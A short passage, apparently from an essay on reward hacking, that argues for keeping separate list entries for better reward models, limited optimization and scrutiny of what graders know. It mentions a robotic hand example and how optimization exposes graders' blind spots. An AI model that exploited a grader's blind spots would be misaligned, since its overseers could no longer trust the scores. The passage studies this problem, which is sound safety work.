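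Leaving an entry off the list does more harm than splitting the list, because a team could improve its reward models, limit its optimization and finish the list without ever asking what its graders know. The objection to splitting is that the entries overlap. The robotic hand belongs under two of them, and optimization often exposes a grader's blind spots, so separate teams might each miss the interaction. That is a reason to study the entries together while still listing them separately.
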